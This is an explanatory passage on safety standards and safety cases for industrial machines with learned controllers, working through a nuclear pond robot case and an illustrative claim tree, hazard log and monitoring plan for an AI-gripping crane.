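ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses this problem more directly, though it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It classifies AI partly by how it is used. At level A, the AI is part of the running safety system, like a machine-learning person detector that stops the crane. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop the safety system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by triggering the overload trip 50 times a year. At level D, the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The example machine's grip controller would be at level C, since its mistakes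 place extra demands on the barriers.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and for Class III no known set of methods is sufficient. A large network whose rules nobody can inspect would probably not belong in Class I. ISO and IEC have been drafting a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples.

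### Standards for robots that balance

Robots that need power to stay upright do not fit the existing standards well. In May 2025, ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots of this kind. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

The standard will apply to robots that can fall over when the power goes off, including four-legged ones, not just to humanoids. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. Defining the group by loss of balance avoids that disagreement. It also suits a safety standard better, because a two-armed robot on a wide wheeled base may look human but won't fall over when its battery runs out.

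According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), the same humanoid may also come under different standards on a production line and in a service role. A new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was awaiting final approval in September. None of the five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots that the review covers had yet been published. European buyers will therefore have more than a year in which the Machinery Regulation applies but ISO 25785-1 is not yet available.

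China has proposed a much larger programme. A draft guideline from its industry ministry calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover subjects including capability tests, safety governance and unique identifiers for robots. The ministry accepted comments on the draft from 25 August to 23 September 2026. The draft is a plan for writing standards, and the number of standards is a poor guide to how safe the robots will be. One good test of how a robot falls while carrying a load could be more useful to a safety case than dozens of standards on terminology and interfaces.

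### Whether the standards are enough

EHS Today argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops for a person. A separate system with predictable logic and a certified performance level (PL) should make that decision, and it should work even if the AI misreads its surroundings. EHS Today considers existing standards adequate for most warehouse robots as long as AI stays out of the safety system, and sees the serious gap in standards for humanoids.

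The EU is more permissive and allows safety components that use machine learning if a notified body assesses them. But requiring this assessment does not give the assessor a way to judge the network.

Peggy Johnson, who runs Agility Robotics, wants American policymakers to rely on voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks, Le Fil Robotique reports. Agility sells humanoid robots, so it has a commercial interest in who sets the rules. Voluntary standards can adapt faster than laws, but a buyer in a hurry may not insist on them.

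Keeping AI out of a lifting machine's safety system is easiest to justify where stopping the machine removes the danger. A certified scanner can stop a driverless truck before it hits someone, whatever the truck's learned software does. But if a crane is holding a casting by its rim, stopping the crane does not make the grip secure. ISO 10218 covers a gripper that loses power, but none of the standards in the table gives an acceptable failure rate for learned grips or a way to measure one. An owner can instead reduce the danger with a barrier that limits the fall, such as the steel tray.

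Keeping AI out entirely could also remove some useful protection. A simple scanner may miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet, while an overhead camera that uses machine learning might detect them. The owner can install both and let either one stop the crane, but count only the scanner when calculating the risk. The camera can then prevent some accidents without anyone having to prove how reliable it is. It may still need outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation because its purpose is to protect people.

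## A complete argument for one lifting machine

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so complete arguments for robots with learned software are hard to find. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes one for a hypothetical robot, with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd. The robot floats on a pond where a nuclear site stores spent fuel under more than 10 m of water. It surveys the pond, steering partly by a learned image classifier. It lifts nothing, but its owner, like the owner of the example machine, must choose between putting a simple barrier around the AI and making part of the AI good enough to rely on.

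### Two answers to a collision

The case gives two ways to stop the robot from hitting the pond's structure or contents.

In Method 1, whiskers surround the robot. When one touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. According to the full case, which Anderson (2022) published online as *RAIN Robot operation SC Strawman*, this guard contains no software, and the propellers also stop if the guard or the controller loses power. The online case's only claim about the intelligent controller is that it will need the guard no more than twice a year. More frequent contact would wear out the guard's parts and tempt operators to ignore or disable it.

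Method 2 lets the robot steer around an obstacle. A conventional sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, detects obstacles alongside the image classifier, and either can trigger a manoeuvre. A rule-based controller then chooses the manoeuvre, and engineers can use a model checker to search for situations in which the rules would lead to a collision. The safety case does not rely on the image classifier. This approach follows *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021), which states that a learned classifier should not drive motors unless something easier to analyse checks its output.

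For Method 2, the online case assumes up to four dangerous situations a year, mostly because of the classifier, and a safety function that fails 3 times in 10,000:

4 × 0.0003 = 0.0012 accidents a year

That is about one in 830 years, and each would give a worker a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts. The calculation is only a sketch. Its failure figures are based on how carefully engineers would build the parts, not on how often real parts have failed. It also adds a chance of failure per use to a chance of failure per year, which are different quantities.

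Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that engineers could use Method 1 straight away. Method 2 was sound in theory but lacked suitable tools. The software for checking the rules was academic and depended on Java, whereas a safety system would preferably use a language and operating system designed for safety-critical work. They also knew of no tool that could check both the actual program code and its timing. Proving that the robot will turn away is of little use if it may turn too late, so they suggested adding a separate timer that stops the robot.

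They expected Method 2 to become feasible in the medium term. Method 1 remains easier to defend, but research has moved towards Method 2. *Safe-ROS*, for example, gives a nuclear inspection robot an independent, verified module that can guide it back. But *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still recommends formal checking only alongside tests and monitoring, partly because large systems have too many states to search.

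A crane cannot copy Method 1 exactly, because it may still be holding a casting by the rim when it has no power, whereas a pond robot would float harmlessly. So the crane's equivalent of the whiskers has to catch the casting.

### The claim tree

Suppose the owner of the example machine hangs the steel tray from the gripper's frame, so that the tray swings under the casting after the trial lift. A fixed program sets the route and height, and the learned controller chooses only the grip. The owner's target is that a falling casting hits somebody at most once in 100,000 years. Every number for the crane in this section is illustrative.

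- Top claim: The crane is acceptably safe when it moves castings within its operating envelope.
  - Operating envelope: Twelve types of casting from one foundry, each weighing 190–210 kg; one fenced indoor route; heights up to 2 m and speeds up to 1 m/s; light of 100–2,000 lux; 50,000 lifts a year.
  - Claim 1: A casting falls on a person less than once in 100,000 years.
    - Claim 1.1: The gripper lets no more than 0.01 castings a year fall to the floor.
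      - Preconditions: Jaw width and pad force are right, and the casting stays up in the trial lift.
      - Barriers: A latch held by the casting's weight keeps the jaws shut. The tray catches all but 1 in 1,000 lost castings. A counter locks the crane after the tenth loss in a year.
      - Safe state: The casting lies in the tray, and the tray rests on the floor.
      - Evidence: 3,000 drops of dummy castings into the tray without a miss; tests of the latch and counter.
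    - Claim 1.2: The hoist and ropes let no more than 0.005 castings a year fall.
      - Preconditions: The ropes hold a steady 260–280 kg, including the tray.
      - Barriers: Two upper limit switches, a torque limiter and a drum brake.
      - Safe state: The casting rests on a stand.
      - Evidence: Snag tests, brake tests and rope inspections.
    - Claim 1.3: Somebody is in the area during no more than 0.05% of lifts.
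      - Preconditions: The gate is locked and the floor is empty.
      - Barrier: The gate stays locked until the casting is down.
      - Safe state: The casting is on the ground before the gate opens.
      - Evidence: 300 failed attempts to open the gate during a lift; a count of how often people try to enter.
    - Claim 1.4: A falling casting hits somebody in the area no more than 1% of the time.
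      - Barrier: The fixed route avoids the places where people stand.
      - Evidence: A month's record of where people stand.
  - Claim 2: The moving load is very unlikely to hit or pin a person.
    - Precondition: The path is clear.
    - Barriers: The locked gate, and a scanner that stops the crane.
    - Safe state: The crane has stopped and the load no longer swings.
    - Evidence: Stop tests with a full load and with crouching dummies.
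  - Claim 3: The crane is very unlikely to run off its rails.
    - Precondition: The position sensor agrees with a fixed marker.
    - Barriers: A travel trip and buffers.
    - Safe state: The crane stands still on its rails.
    - Evidence: Full-speed tests of both barriers.
  - Claim 4: A casting is very unlikely to topple onto somebody after release.
    - Preconditions: The landing place is flat, and a learned network judges from a picture that the casting's widest face is down.
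    - Barrier: None that is independent of the network.
    - Safe state: The casting stands on its widest face.
    - Evidence: 3,000 landings without a topple.
  - Claim 5: A stranded casting is very unlikely to injure the recovery crew.
    - Preconditions: The crew has disconnected the learned controller and inspected the load.
    - Barrier: A strong stand under the casting.
    - Safe state: The casting rests on the stand.
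    - Evidence: A full rehearsal before the crane enters service.
  - Claim 6: No further safety measure is reasonably practicable.
    - Evidence: A comparison with a conveyor, a lower route and a second gripper.

The four parts of Claim 1 combine as follows:

(0.01 + 0.005) × 0.0005 × 0.01 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ people hit a year

or one in about 13 million years. The calculation contains no figure for how often the controller chooses a bad grip. The pond robot's owner has to claim that the controller will seldom need the guard, but on the crane a counter enforces the limit. If a bad update makes the controller lose castings every day, the crane stops working within a fortnight.

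Nobody should take 13 million years as a prediction. The figure is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter:

| What turns out to be wrong | Average time between people hit (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 million years |
| The counter fails and the crane loses 500 castings a year | 400,000 years |
| People bypass the gate, so someone is there during 5% of lifts | 130,000 years |
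| The tray has jammed and catches nothing | 20,000 years |
| The tray has jammed and people bypass the gate | 200 years |

The case survives a bypassed gate on its own, but a jammed tray breaks the target.

Putting all the barriers into one argument also shows a conflict between them. If the tray weighs 30 kg, the normal load rises from 240 to 270 kg. When this load accelerates upwards at 0.5 m/s², it pulls on the ropes as hard as 284 kg at rest, only 6 kg below the overload trip's setting. The owner has to revise every weight limit in the lifting sequence and recalculate the travel filter. If the ropes break when the load is 2 m up, it hits the floor with 5,300 J of energy instead of 4,700 J.

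### A row of the hazard log

Yang and colleagues recommend a hazard log that the owner keeps up to date, with a row for each hazard that nobody would tolerate without protection. Here is a row for a lost casting, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The jaws close on an oily rim, the trial lift does not reveal it, and the casting slips out at 2 m |
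| Who could be harmed | Anyone under or beside the route |
| Severity and exposure | Death; someone is in the area during 0.05% of lifts |
| Preventive control | Trial lift at half the normal gripping force |
| Detector | A switch that registers when the jaws snap shut |
| Fallback and safe state | The tray catches the casting, and a fixed program lowers it to the floor |
| Verification test | 3,000 drops into the tray |
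| Evidence | Tray test report, second edition |
| Owner | The factory's lifting manager |
| What reopens the row | A new gripper, tray or type of casting; oilier castings; any lost casting |

The last field matters most for a machine that changes often. Retraining the grip network is not on the list, because the tray should work with any grip the network produces. Leaving it off would be a mistake if the new version dropped castings end first and the tray had been tested only with castings dropped flat.

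### How much still rests on the learned policy

Yang and colleagues also propose a measure for the whole log:

share with independent barriers = critical hazards with a barrier independent of the learned policy ÷ all critical hazards

The example machine has five critical hazards, one for each of the first five claims. Four of them, or 80%, have a barrier that is independent of the learned policy, which is the trained part of the controller. The exception is the toppling casting in Claim 4. If the owner retrains the network that identifies which face is down, the 3,000 landings no longer support that claim, but most of the other evidence remains valid. A cradle that holds the casting upright on any face would raise the share of hazards with an independent barrier to 100%.

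The measure does not account for how good the barriers are, and Yang and colleagues warn against using it as a pass mark or a measure of the remaining risk. A gate lock that fails half the time would count as much as one that fails once in 1,000 attempts. Listing the falling casting as twelve hazards, one for each type of casting, would raise the share to 15 out of 16, or 94%, without making anyone safer. Knowing which hazards lack an independent barrier is therefore more useful than knowing the percentage.

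### "Safe anyway"

A well-organized argument tree can still support a false conclusion. The Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in 2006 had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and Safety Cases* that fuel leaked onto hot pipes and caused a fire in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

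BAE Systems, which did much of the work, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fatal hazard was among these. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces a summary that blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

The crane's owner could make the same assumption within months. The crane makes 25,000 lifts in six months, and doing so without dropping a casting rules out only drop rates above about 12 per 100,000 lifts, or six castings a year.

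ONR lists the failings that Haddon-Cave found in poor safety cases. Several could easily appear in the crane's:

| Failing | How it might look on the crane |
|---|---|
| Describing the machine as designed and ignoring its age | The tray's test results date from when its hinges were new |
| Leaving out the people who operate and maintain it | Nobody asked the workers how often they go in to clean the camera |
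| Giving minor hazards as much attention as major ones | The report has forty pages on pinched fingers and two on the tray |
| Setting out to show that the machine is safe | The owner bought the crane first and wrote Claim 6 afterwards |

Tim Kelly's list of traps, which ONR reprints, includes claiming that all hazards are under control while citing a hazard log that shows a more complicated situation. The crane's owner would fall into this trap by reporting the toppling hazard as closed because 3,000 landings went well. Ready-made arguments carry a related risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides one for a safety monitor on a machine with learned parts. A template can save work and remind the owner of missing claims, but somebody still has to check whether it fits this crane.

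### Where the crane's argument could break

The tree does not account for the moments when the tray is not under the casting. The tray has to swing away before the casting lands, and it cannot swing in until the casting has cleared its stand. If one in ten of the gripper's drops happens in those moments, about one casting a year falls from up to 30 cm with no tray beneath it. The 13 million years then drops to about 200,000. The 3,000 drop tests could not reveal this, because the tray was in place for all of them.

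Shared causes of failure increase the risk even more. Suppose one electronic unit controls both the tray and the gate lock, and a fault disables both for one day every ten years. On that day people can walk in and nothing would catch a dropped casting. The risk from that one day, averaged over the decade, is about 18 times the risk from everything else in the calculation. The pond case has a similar weakness in Method 2. According to the online case, the collision sensor and the rule-based controller share a compartment and a power source, and no second system makes the avoidance decisions. For the crane, separate power supplies and separate logic for the tray and the gate would probably reduce the risk more than a better tray would.

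Evidence from another site can also mislead. In an invented example, Yang and colleagues give a robot success rates of 88%, 86% and 72% at three sites, for an average of 82%. A safety case for the third site that quoted the average would overstate the robot's performance there by ten percentage points. If the crane's maker tested the tray at a plant with dry castings, the results may not hold for oily castings that slide across the tray.

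### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases are effective. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found very little serious research on the subject. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and the three researchers regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. A proper comparison would be expensive, because a company would have to develop the same system twice. All three work at the University of York, and Hawkins helped to write both AMLAS and SACE, so this criticism comes from within the field.

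A serious objection to safety cases is that someone who sets out to argue that a machine is safe will notice mainly the evidence in favour. A safety case also costs money that could pay for other safety work, and some critics would rather spend it on following detailed standards. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), but their opinion could reflect the same bias towards favourable evidence.

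Some of the most direct evidence comes from hospitals. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined 13 safety cases from a programme at nine British hospitals and drew on 143 interviews with project teams and senior leaders. Writing the cases sometimes uncovered unknown hazards, and teams used the cases to ask for more support. Senior leaders were less confident that the cases could assure them that care was safe. Some also worried that the work took resources from problems that were already harming patients. The study relied on documents and interviews, so it cannot show whether fewer patients came to harm.

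This supports using safety cases to find hazards more than it supports treating them as proof of safety. The crane's owner could judge the exercise by what it changes. Months of work are partly justified if they lead to a cradle at the landing place and separate power for the gate, but probably not if they produce only a document.

### Making the argument easier to prove wrong

The Nimrod safety case had independent review, which is the usual reply to these criticisms. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, but the safety case still "missed the key dangers", according to an extract from the Nimrod Review published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kelly observed that even where people have the skill to build an argument, the skill to challenge one is often missing. Rather than just asking reviewers to approve a report, the crane's owner could, for example,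 give them a week with the machine and a dummy, and ask them to find any way to get the dummy hit.

The owner can also write the objections into the tree. Specialists call a reason why a claim might be false a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts examples from published work into seven broad categories. The researchers often came across partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters at all. For the tray, the owner might write:

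- Claim: The tray catches all but 1 in 1,000 lost castings.
  - Unless the casting falls end first. Answer: Repeat the drop tests with castings on end.
  - Unless the hinge has worn. Answer: Test the tray regularly.
  - Unless the tray has already swung away. Answer: None yet.

An unanswered objection leaves a manager with a specific choice of whether to lower the speed near the landing place, redesign the tray, or accept the risk and sign for it.

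Phased deployment limits the harm if the safety case has missed an objection. Yang and colleagues suggest first running new software in the background, without letting it move anything, and then releasing it to a few machines or for a restricted task. The team compares it with the old version and extends or withdraws it according to limits set in advance. On the crane, a new grip network could first choose grips for the day's castings while the old network still controlled the lifts. This would reveal strange choices but not whether the grips would hold. The new network could then make 3,000 lifts at 0.3 m with nobody in the building.

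Interventions complicate the results of such a trial. If a supervisor stops 12 of the 3,000 lifts because the grip looks wrong, nobody knows whether those castings would have fallen. Even if no casting is dropped, the share of bad grips in the trial could be between zero and 0.4%. Counting all 12 as failures gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.65%, more than six times the 1-in-1,000 requirement for the network.

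After release, the owner needs indicators that show when an assumption has failed:

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper loses no more than ten castings a year | Times the jaws snap shut | Two in a month |
| The tray catches nearly every lost casting | A regular test with a dummy casting | One miss |
| Someone is in the area during no more than 25 lifts a year | People the scanner detects during a lift | Three in a month |
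| The castings are no oilier than those in the tests | Failed trial lifts | Five in a week |
| The crane stops as quickly as it did when new | Measured stopping distance | 10% longer |

The tray shows how often such checks have to happen. If it jams once in ten years and the owner tests it weekly, the jam goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. That is about 1/1,000 of the ten years, which is the tray's whole allowance for failure. Daily tests would use only a seventh of that allowance.

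The last row matters because a safety distance can become too short without any visible change. In another invented example from Yang and colleagues, a new robot must stay 1.90 m from a person. Later its brakes weaken, its reactions slow by 0.06 seconds and its sensors become less precise, so it must stay 2.86 m away. At 2 m, the robot would still pass the original check but would be 86 cm too close.

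Some changes are also outside the owner's control. A cleaning contractor may switch to a product that leaves the floor slippery, or the foundry may use a different oil. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the acceptable range for each such condition, who is responsible for it, how and when somebody checks it, and who must give notice of a change. ONR normally expects a full review of a nuclear safety case at least every ten years. An owner who retrains a crane's software every month could go through 120 versions in that time, so somebody with the authority to stop the crane has to check the indicators every week.
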